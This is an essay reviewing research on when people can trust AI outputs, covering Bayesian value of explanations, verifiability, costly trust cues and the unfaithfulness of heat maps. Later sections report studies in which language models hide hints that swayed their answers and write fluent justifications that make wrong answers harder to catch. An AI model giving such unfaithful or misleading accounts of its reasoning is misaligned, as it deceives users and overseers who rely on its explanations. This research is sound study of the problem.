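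A 2023 study of 758 business consultants found something similar with OpenAI's GPT-4. Consultants who used it performed about 40% better on a product-innovation task, which the model was good at. On a business problem for which it lacked relevant context, their answers were 23% worse than those of consultants without it. Buijsman thinks reduced effort was probably the cause here too. GPT-4 is now old, but a much better model could still cause the same problem, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

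None of this shows that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that lists of important features and counterfactual explanations have done little to improve people's decisions. But he notes that people who saw them were also no better at predicting what the model would do, and concludes that the explanations had failed to produce understanding. If he is right, the studies don't show that understanding is useless. They are still evidence against the explanations they tested.

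His positive evidence is limited. In a few studies, explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced over-reliance and improved performance. In another, by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much after it began making more mistakes.

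Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes over time. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Many errors are subtler, and engineers might fix them more easily if they knew why the model made them. A person contesting a decision may also accept all the facts but object to the reasoning, and to do that they need to know what the reasoning was.

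Other philosophers would want explanations even if explanations didn't change outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need them to look after their interests within systems of rules and to hold others to account. Cheon (2025) connects explicability with the warranted trust of people subject to algorithmic decisions.

Buijsman's conclusion is more modest than his title suggests. If an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, he sees no outcome-based argument against using it instead of a less accurate process that people can explain. He would prefer to use opaque systems where nobody has to decide whether to accept their verdicts. In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, for example, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and the patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. A health insurer let an AI system approve claims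 automatically, but sent the rest to employees who assessed them without its help.

These arrangements protect patients and customers without requiring them to judge the AI. But they depend on an institution with trained staff, so they don't help someone using a skin-checking app on their own.

### Trust in the evaluation

A lay user who trusts an app because of its record is trusting whoever tested it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe extrinsic trust, which comes from a model's behaviour, as in essence trust in the evaluation. They compare it to trusting a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous exams. The patient has evidence that the doctor's reasoning tends to work, even without following it.

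Extrinsic trust can come from three sources:

- **Expert opinion.** An expert examines the system and vouches for it. The expert may have nothing at stake, and whether to believe them is a matter of trust between people.
- **Deployment data.** These are the cases that the system meets in real use. They are realistic, but nobody controls which cases turn up, and the right answers are often missing. If people with low scores never see a doctor, the company may never hear about the melanomas its app missed.
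- **Test sets.** These are collections of cases with known answers. Researchers can build them to check something specific, such as whether a model works equally well for people of different races, but they represent real use imperfectly.

Extrinsic trust is warranted only if both the model and its evaluation are trustworthy. A trustworthy evaluation uses correctly labeled cases that match the ones people will later rely on the model for, and it measures what users want from the system. Conditions also must not change much after the test.

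A mismatch between test data and real use can make a model's warnings much less reliable, even if the model works as before. Suppose an app correctly flags 90% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of harmless moles. In a test set of 1,000 photographs, half of them melanomas, it flags 450 melanomas and 50 harmless moles, so 90% of its warnings are right. Now suppose that only 10 of every 1,000 photographs from ordinary users show melanomas. The app flags 9 of those and 99 harmless moles, so only about 8% of its warnings are right, although its overall accuracy is still 90%. A user who took 90% as the chance that a warning was right would be badly misled, and most lay users would have no way of noticing.

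### How a novice can judge the experts

Lay users therefore have to rely on experts to judge whether an evaluation was any good, and experts may disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who did much to develop reliabilism, asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice could reasonably choose between two rival experts, and considered five kinds of evidence.

The novice can listen to the experts' arguments but often cannot judge the technical claims in them. They might instead notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. This is some evidence of expertise, although a quick and confident speaker can give the same impression without expertise.

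The novice can also ask how many other experts agree. Goldman argues that numbers alone may mean very little. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Given what the first expert believes, a second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if

P(second agrees | claim true) > P(second agrees | claim false).

A blind follower is certain to repeat a source's claim whether it is true or false. Ten websites that repeat an app company's accuracy figure are in much the same position, but a hospital that ran its own test is not.

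Goldman's other kinds of evidence are credentials and other experts' assessments, signs of an expert's interests or biases, and past track records. He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, the novice has good reason to believe the astronomer has some expertise, even without learning any astronomy.

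This works less well for a skin app. Its users see few outcomes of their own, and someone with a low score may not find out for years that the score was wrong. They need somebody else to collect the outcomes, preferably somebody with no stake in the result.

Outside organisations examine some of the most advanced AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has also tested OpenAI models.

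By Goldman's criteria, tests like these are better evidence than a company's claims about itself, because the testers have expertise and do not work for the company. A novice should still ask what the testers could not examine or publish, and whether they depend on the company's goodwill for future access. These testing organisations mainly study the risks of advanced models, so a favourable report would be little evidence that a chatbot is right about a user's mole.

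### A good record and a single case

Even an excellent evaluation of a system across many cases leaves the user unsure whether to trust it in the one case they have to decide. Durán and Pozzi raise this as an objection to computational reliabilism. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system that is generally reliable but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. Under the theory, the system still counts as reliable. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors are entitled to keep relying on it as before, or should first reconsider the conditions under which they use it.

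One error barely affects a long record. If a system has been right on 9,000 of 10,000 patients, one more mistake lowers its accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Abandoning the system over that mistake would be unreasonable if the alternatives were worse. But the mistake may be the first sign that the system fails on a certain kind of patient, which its overall accuracy would not show.

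Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that distinguish the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong, rather than trusting its general performance. A careful evaluation can supply some of these patterns by reporting results for separate groups of cases. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, it would report results for the sharp photographs separately from results for those that were blurred or full of hair.

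But smaller groups give less certain results. The app got 12 of the 20 poor photographs right, so a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on them runs from about 36% to 81%. That range just includes the 80% acceptance threshold from the earlier calculation, so we can't quite rule out that the app is good enough to follow on such photographs. A user with a blurred picture of a mole on the sole of the foot might want results for that combination, but the test set may contain no examples of it.

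Testers can also report results only for the groups they thought to examine. If nobody recorded which photographs had a ruler beside the mole, users can't look up how well the model performs on them. An explanation could in principle help here, because it concerns the user's own photograph and doesn't depend on finding enough others like it.

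## How an explanation can reveal reliability

An explanation can help someone judge a single output only if it is evidence about whether that output is right. A barometer is evidence of rain because its needle usually drops before rain and not before sunshine. Its owner also has to be able to read the dial and know that a low reading means rain. A barometer with a painted-on needle would be useless because the needle couldn't respond to air pressure.

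### Four conditions

The same conditions apply to the skin app's heat map. The map has to look different when the score is wrong than when it is right. The user also has to be able to see the difference, which they might miss if it is only a slightly paler red or if they have to click a small link to open the map.

The user then has to know what the difference means, for example that a glow on a ruler beside the mole suggests the model is unreliable. Finally, the explanation has to be hard to fake. If a developer could make the glow land on the mole whatever the model was doing, a well-placed glow would not be evidence that the model was reliable.

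In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) draw a similar list from psychological research on how people judge each other's personalities. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so people go by cues such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. Schlicker and colleagues propose that people judge AI systems in the same way. The accuracy of their judgements depends on whether relevant cues exist and are available, and on whether people notice them and interpret them correctly.

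Their model has no separate condition about faking, but one of their examples shows why it needs one. People tend to trust systems that seem human, and a designer can make any system seem human regardless of what it can do.

### How far an explanation should change a user's mind

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Its explanations look sensible for 90% of its right outputs and for 45% of its wrong ones. This is what happens over 1,000 outputs:

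| | Explanation looks sensible | Explanation looks poor | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Output is wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Share that are right | 89% | 42% | 80% |

A user who knows these figures should start at 0.80, move up to 0.89 after a sensible explanation and move down to 0.42 after a poor one. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

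odds after the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | right) / P(explanation | wrong).

The odds that the model is right start at 4 to 1. Sensible explanations are twice as common when the model is right as when it is wrong, so seeing one doubles the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. The ratio at the end of the formula measures how diagnostic the explanation is. In this example, a poor explanation changes the odds much more than a sensible one, because sensible explanations are common even when the model is wrong.

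The explanation is valuable here because it changes what the user does. With the gains and losses used earlier, a wrong output loses four times as much as a right one gains. Following all 1,000 outputs therefore yields 800 − 200 × 4 = 0, while following only those with sensible explanations yields 720 − 90 × 4 = 360, or 0.36 per decision.

Now suppose that 90% of explanations look sensible whether the output is right or wrong. The ratio is 1, so the probability that the output is right stays at 0.80 whatever the explanation looks like. A user who assumes the first set of figures will estimate this probability at 0.89 for nine outputs out of ten and over-trust the model on those outputs.

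This mistake can leave people worse off than if they had ignored the model. Suppose a wrong output loses someone six times as much as a right one gains, and ignoring the model gains them nothing. Their threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86, so without explanations they would ignore the model. If they believe that the explanations are diagnostic, they will follow every output with a sensible one. Over 1,000 outputs, their net gain is 720 − 90 × 6 = 180 if that belief is correct and 720 − 180 × 6 = −360 if it is not.

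The user can't tell which situation they are in by studying the explanations, because most explanations look sensible in both. The situations differ in how explanations look when the model is wrong, and someone has to measure that difference on cases with known answers.

Even a diagnostic explanation may be too weak to change a decision. Someone who considers a missed melanoma 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the doctor has a threshold of 0.99, well above 0.89. Reaching it from 0.80 would require a ratio of about 25. If 90% of right outputs came with sensible explanations, fewer than 4% of wrong ones could.

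### Knowing what good reasoning looks like

The example assumed that the user can tell a sensible explanation from a poor one. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues make this a requirement for intrinsic trust, meaning trust that comes from a model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reached its output, and that process must match the user's prior views of how to reason well about the task.

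These views don't have to be expert ones. One of their examples is the view that a model should not base a decision on the number of commas in a text. A person who knows no law could apply it to a model that assesses legal contracts. They also describe a doctor who supports a claim by citing respected studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as they know that the studies are respected and support the doctor's claim.

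The same explanations are less diagnostic for users who know less about the task. Suppose the table above describes how a dermatologist would sort the explanations, with 190 of them looking poor. A layperson might notice only the 30 most absurd ones, of which 10 belong to right outputs and 20 to wrong ones. The other 970 would look sensible, and 790 of them belong to right outputs. A sensible-looking explanation should therefore raise the layperson's belief that the output is right only from 0.80 to 0.81.

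*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of knowledge that help people spot errors. The first, relevance, is knowledge of which parts of the input should matter. For example, someone may know that race should play no part in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The second, mechanism, is knowledge of how a part should matter. Someone who believes that educated defendants reoffend less often would doubt a model that counted education against a defendant.

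People's views about a task can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review was fake. The word was a useful clue because the fake reviews in the dataset were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most readers would consider the word irrelevant and distrust the output, but a user who rejected outputs for that reason would have rejected some correct ones. Chen and colleagues hope that explanations can also teach people such patterns, but a user would first have to believe that the strange explanation was right.

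### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that seems to contradict the worked example. They consider an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs, predictions and true answers are statistically related. This reasoner updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If they already have the input and the prediction, an explanation computed from those two adds nothing:

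*R*(input, prediction, explanation) = *R*(input, prediction),

where *R* is the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with that information.

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If someone can produce one signal from another without learning anything more about the truth, the new signal is a "garbling" of the original. An ideal reasoner never does better with the garbling than with the original. For example, if a display turns a temperature of 31.4 degrees into the word "hot", the word is a garbling of the temperature, and someone who already has the exact temperature learns nothing from the word.

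A program calculates an explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation is a garbling of them. Adding it therefore can't raise the ideal reasoner's payoff. It can't lower the payoff either, because the reasoner can ignore it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already made this point in a footnote.

The explanation did help the user in the worked example, because they were not using all the information in the photograph. Suppose the explanations look poor for exactly the 190 photographs that contain a ruler. An ideal reasoner would see the ruler and know that the model is right on only 42% of such photographs, so a heat map highlighting the ruler would add nothing. A layperson can also see the ruler, but doesn't know that it matters until the map highlights it.

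The result is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies to the model's score too, and scores can still help people. The model calculates its score from the photograph, so the score is also a garbling, and the ideal reasoner has no use for it. The result wouldn't apply if the app found an old photograph of the same mole that neither the user nor the model had considered, since that would be new information.

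Chen and colleagues reached a related conclusion three years earlier. They distinguish between understanding what the right answer is, what the model will answer, and when the model is wrong. An explanation derived only from the model can help people predict an answer they haven't seen. But Chen and colleagues prove that once people have seen the answer, the explanation can't help them work out whether it is right unless they have some knowledge of the task.

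Their proof assumes that the model gives the best answer it can with the information it contains, but real models may not. In the worked example, outputs with poor explanations were right only 42% of the time. If the question had only two possible answers, a program that reversed those outputs would be right 58% of the time. The program would need the error rates, but no information about skin.

### Limited and uninformed users

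Hullman and colleagues describe two ways in which people fall short of the ideal and might benefit from an explanation. Misinformed people take in only part of what the input contains. For example, someone may look at a photograph of a mole and notice little more than that it is brown and roundish. An explanation helps them if they find it easier to learn from than the photograph itself.

Misoptimizing people have sound beliefs but don't reliably act on them, perhaps because they are short of time. They can compare the features an explanation highlights with the ones they would have considered. If the features match, they can give the prediction more weight, and if not, rely more on their own judgement.

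Both kinds of people know something about the task and can compare the explanation with what they know. Hullman and colleagues also consider uninformed people, who don't know how the inputs relate to the right answers or how often the predictions are right. They have no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. An explanation can help them only if it contains the missing information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

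Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort texts by topic. A model labels one text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with that label, but still can't tell whether the label is right. Few lay users know this little about moles, but a heat map of a chest X-ray might leave many of them similarly unable to judge the model's answer.

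As one remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest including error rates in the explanation. Users of the review detector might learn that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. Similarly, the skin app could add to its heat map: "When the model relies on the area around the mole, it is right 42% of the time." Users don't need to know any dermatology to use that sentence. However, the percentage then provides nearly all the useful information, and the user would lose little if the app left out the map.

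An accuracy figure also has to apply to the person using the system. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, want a system that classifies melanomas with 90% accuracy. The system they are considering is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the person with light skin. An average across all users would mislead at least one of them.

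Users who know a lot about a task can judge explanations better but have less to gain from them. Hullman and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with this in mind. In one, people decided whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative, which most people can do by reading them. The explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

In the other experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by about 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Much of the gain probably came from something other than what the explanations contained, because highlighting random words, which gives no information about the model or the review, also raised accuracy by 7 points.

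### Explanations that let people check the answer

Someone who can check an answer doesn't need to know how reliable its source is. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make checking possible. In its main example, an AI system answers that a maze can be solved and highlights a path from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can trace the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the highlighted path, they would have to trust the system blindly, ignore it or solve the maze themselves.

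Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of problems in computer science that seem very hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. One example is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take exponentially long, but a person can check a proposed one by going through the connections one at a time.

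A valid path proves that the maze has a way through. In Bayesian terms, when a model claims there is a way through, showing a valid path raises to 1 the probability that its answer is right.

An invalid path is weaker evidence, because the maze may have another way out. Fok and Weld also expect some incomplete explanations to help, such as a line that covers 90% of the path. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, they predict that a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the user can't compare it with paths to the other two. The system would have to show the shortest path to each exit.

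An AI system that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can easily check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them both see immediately whether it is right. If they accept its correct answers and sort the other images themselves, Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's to 55%.

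Most explanations are harder to check than a path through a maze. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To discover this, the user has to read the whole review, which is the work they wanted the system to save them. Highlighting works much better when a user asks where Albert Einstein was born and the system highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source.

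The film review shows how a system can be wrong for a plausible reason, but a system can also be right for a bad reason. If a lung-cancer system highlights something outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious, but the patient may have cancer anyway. Fok and Weld point out that the doctor must then make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time. Such a warning can still be valuable to a lay user, even if it saves no work. Someone who sees that a low melanoma score is based on the bathroom tiles can disregard the score and make an appointment.

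Some answers can't be checked by anyone when the decision has to be made. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on future events. Other answers can be checked only by people who know the subject. The maze suits lay users because almost everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, whereas fewer people know what a ragged border on a mole means.

On this account, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument for it afterwards. Others can check that argument even though it doesn't describe how the person reached the answer. The weights of a large linear model describe its decision exactly, but users can't use them to check the answer.

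Fok and Weld support their theory with a list of 29 tasks from published studies. They count a task as a success if people working with the AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. By their assessment, explanations let people check the system's recommendations in five tasks, and all five were successes. Only three of the other 24 were successes, and in those three, people did well even when they saw only the system's recommendations and confidence.

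The result is unusually clean, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable when the studies' results were already public. In a newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. The researchers caution that this isn't evidence that people could tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Hullman and colleagues reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable to be useful. An explanation can also help by being correlated with the truth. The worked example supports them, since nobody could verify an output from a sensible explanation, yet the explanations were worth 0.36 per decision. But users could get that benefit only if they knew roughly how strong the correlation was. They wouldn't need to know this if they could check the answer themselves, as they can by tracing a path through a maze.

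### Explanations that are hard to fake

Nobody can fake a valid path either, because a maze with no solution has no valid path to draw. Most explanations lack this protection. A developer can produce heat maps for a bad image model as easily as for a good one, and a language model can write an argument for a wrong answer.

A company can make explanations less useful without meaning to deceive anyone. If it tries several ways of explaining its model and keeps the one that users find most sensible, it may well pick one that also looks sensible when the model is wrong. The 45% in the worked example would then rise towards 90%, and users who had learned to rely on sensible explanations would have no way of noticing.

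Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, discuss explanations as one of many "trustworthiness cues", meaning any information in a system that contributes to users' judgements of trust. They call a cue warranted if the people who build the system use it truthfully, if it reflects something that bears on the model's trustworthiness (such as its ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process), and if it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgements.

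The last condition depends on the audience as well as the cue. Liao and Sundar think a cue is more likely to meet it if users are able and motivated to examine the cue carefully. It is also more likely to meet it if it doesn't trigger a misleading rule of thumb, such as that a system with explanations must be capable. The same heat map could therefore be a warranted cue for a dermatologist but an unwarranted one for a patient.

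Liao and Sundar illustrate their approach with HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms. One of its intended users is "Eric", who likes new technology but isn't an expert in AI or health. Eric is unlikely to be able to examine an explanation of a diagnosis closely, so the app's designers would need to be especially careful about the impression the explanation gives at a glance. The app also sends its suggestions to the patient's doctor to verify, a check that doesn't depend on Eric's judgement.

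To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues. They borrow the idea from costly signalling theory in evolutionary psychology, which holds that a signal tends to stay reliable if sending it is too demanding for individuals who lack the quality it advertises. Their examples include thorough documentation, a record of good audits and certification by an established review board. They also consider a user-friendly visual explanation more expensive than an accuracy figure.

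However, a costly signal separates good models from bad ones only if it is harder to produce for a bad model. A good visual explanation costs about the same to build for either, so a company with enough money can afford one even for a bad model. The polished interface in the earlier example had the same weakness. An independent audit can meet the requirement, because a bad model is likely to fail a rigorous test however much its developer spends.

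Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If a small company has an excellent skin app but can't afford an audit, users who have learned to look for one will distrust the app without good reason.

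## Whether real explanations separate right answers from wrong ones

The earlier worked example assumed that 90% of a model's right outputs and 45% of its wrong ones came with sensible-looking explanations. For a real system, researchers can measure these percentages before involving lay users, by comparing the explanations of right and wrong outputs.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

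*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the written justifications that language models give with their answers. It defines error verifiability as how well a justification enables a reader to tell whether the answer is correct. Raters judged each answer once alone and once with its justification. They were mostly small language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because collecting human judgements on this scale was not feasible.

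Counting how often raters are right would be misleading. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time without reading anything. Balanced verifiability, or *v*<sub>bal</sub>, avoids this by sorting answers into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. *v*<sub>bal</sub> is the average, across the four groups, of how often the rater is correct after reading the justification. The rater who accepts everything scores 0 in both groups of wrong answers and 1 in both groups of right answers, so their *v*<sub>bal</sub> is 0.5 out of a possible 1.

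These are the results for Tulu 3.1, a small open model, on grade-school arithmetic problems at four stages of its training:

| | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 0.324 | 0.659 | 0.822 | 0.882 |
| Wrong answer, rater first accepted it | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Wrong answer, rater first rejected it | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
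| Right answer, rater first rejected it | 0.633 | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| Right answer, rater first accepted it | 0.716 | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| *v*<sub>bal</sub> | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.839 |

Preference training adjusts a model towards the kinds of answers that evaluators prefer. After that stage, *v*<sub>bal</sub> fell from 0.854 to (0.602 + 0.824 + 0.889 + 0.977) / 4 = 0.823. Most of the fall came from wrong answers that had fooled raters without justifications. With justifications, raters caught 71.7% of these before preference training but only 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every answer more fluent, which removes cues that might have revealed the wrong ones.

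They conclude that later training does not consistently improve verifiability, but their figures are slightly more favourable. For both models they followed through training, *v*<sub>bal</sub> was 0.05 to 0.13 higher at the end than at the start on all four benchmarks. Most of that gain came from raters accepting right answers more often. When raters had already recognised an answer as wrong, the final model's justifications changed their minds more often than the base model's did in all eight comparisons.

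### Errors of more accurate models

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower *v*<sub>bal</sub>. On the arithmetic problems, the small model OLMo 2 was right 75% of the time and had a *v*<sub>bal</sub> of 0.760, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and had a *v*<sub>bal</sub> of 0.569. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without seeing a justification, they caught 47% after reading OLMo 2's justifications, but only 7% after reading DeepSeek-V3's. One exception to the pattern was Llama 4 Maverick on competition mathematics, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest *v*<sub>bal</sub> of the seven.

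This doesn't show that better models write more deceptive justifications. Better models make fewer mistakes, and the ones they still make are probably on harder questions, which raters would struggle with anyway. The samples of mistakes are also small, since each benchmark had 200 questions and a model that is right on 96% of them gets only about eight wrong.

Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct answers. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that about 6.7% of the official answers are wrong in MMLU, a collection of exam questions that Zhu and colleagues used. DeepSeek-V3 matched the official answers on 83% of its MMLU questions. If it gave the true answer wherever the official one was wrong, roughly 40% of its supposed mistakes were correct, and raters were right to accept them.

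The test conditions differed too. Raters could write out some reasoning before judging an answer on its own, but had to judge a justified answer immediately. They may have missed some errors because of that restriction.

The choice of conditions was based on a small study of 19 university students who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English. Each student judged eight competition problems with only the answer and eight with a justification too. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is about four judgements, which is weak evidence that justifications do harm. But there was no sign that they helped these students, who could often work out for themselves whether an answer was right.

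Language models that had to judge immediately improved much more, from 55.0% without justifications to 84.8% with them. But the starting figure was low because the researchers had selected problems on which immediate judgements of the answers alone would be wrong about half the time. The students and the model raters agreed only moderately, and someone who knows no mathematics might respond to the justifications differently from either group.

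### What made justifications more useful

Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications to be in numbered steps, more formal or shorter, without changing the answers. On the arithmetic problems, all three styles lowered *v*<sub>bal</sub> for all three models tested, by up to 0.080. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

Another experiment tested hedging, which means rewriting answers to sound uncertain when the model's confidence was low. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, hedging only the least confident answers should have worked best. In most cases, hedging every answer or none worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

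Cross-checking helped in mathematics. A language model compared each answer with alternative answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out any disagreements. This raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by 0.024 to 0.083 across three models and two mathematics benchmarks. Cross-checking did not reliably help with factual questions, perhaps because comparing several unsupported claims doesn't show which is true.

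For factual questions, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the justification, and added a note beside any claim it judged wrong or could not verify. This raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by 0.026 to 0.086.

Both successful methods added information that the original justification lacked. The fact-checking method is a second opinion from a stronger model, and a user with access to that model might do better to ask it the question directly.

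### Explanations that make every answer more acceptable

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of adding a plausible explanation to an answer. They had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. One of the 14, GPT-5.4 mini, had written all the answers and their explanations. Of the answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong.

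Without explanations, the judges accepted 77% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With ordinary justifications, they accepted 87% and 70%. They had been 1.33 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and the explanations lowered this ratio to 1.24, so acceptance became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. Rejections became rarer but somewhat better evidence that an answer was wrong. The explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

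Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, so extra text alone didn't persuade them. An explanation written for a different question made them reject far more answers, including many right ones. They could tell when an explanation didn't fit its answer, but a model's explanation of its own wrong answer usually does fit.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, caught more wrong answers with explanations than without, although GPT-5.6 Luna was more lenient when given explanations on a separate set of images. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that more convincing explanations also made human users worse at detecting wrong answers.

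### Heat maps and what a model has learned

An explanation is less likely to expose a model's errors if it doesn't describe what the model is doing. Researchers have doubted for years that heat maps do this faithfully, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, recounts some of the history. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods can be insensitive to a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that heat maps marked as important, retrained the models, and found that several methods did little better than choosing pixels at random. Later researchers found that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort such tests.

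Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heat maps reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. They trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each and gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

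The models trained with the useful watermark learned to rely on it. Their score for ranking dogs above cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. A good heat map should therefore have highlighted the watermark much more strongly for these models than for the others.

Instead, all five methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, including models trained on images without watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

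This casts serious doubt on whether a glow on a ruler beside a mole would warn the user. The ruler might glow because it has sharp edges, even if the model had learned nothing from rulers. One of the five methods Clark and colleagues tested was Integrated Gradients, which Ventura and colleagues used for their skin-cancer panel. The test used cats and dogs with default settings, so the result may not fully apply to skin images, but someone should check before users learn to interpret the glow.

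A model can have a good reason to use an uninformative part of an image. For example, it might detect a watermark in order to subtract it and identify the animal underneath. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that explanations often highlight such "suppressor variables", which confuses users who expect highlighted features to be evidence for the answer. But suppression can't explain why explanations also highlighted the watermark for models trained on images without watermarks.

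Choosing a more faithful method is difficult because tests of faithfulness can disagree. Suppose a mole's ragged border and its dark centre are each enough for a high score, and a map highlights only the border. The map passes a test in which researchers erase everything except the border, because the score stays high. It fails a test in which they erase only the border, because the dark centre keeps the score high. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests that rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

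### Written reasoning that omits its causes

Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

Models that reason at length before answering also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two such models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

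Young extended the test to 12 openly available models and found that they acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. When a hint suggested that somebody already favoured a particular answer, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. If chatbots behave similarly outside such tests, someone who writes "I think this mole is harmless" could get an answer that agrees and gives medical reasons, with no sign that the remark influenced it.

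Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although final answers are also shorter and leave out many other things. Either way, a user who reads only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

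As Fok and Weld argue, people who can check an argument don't need it to describe how the model reached its answer. Omissions from the argument matter more to users who can't check it and treat it as a record of the model's reasons.

### Self-explanations that predict behaviour

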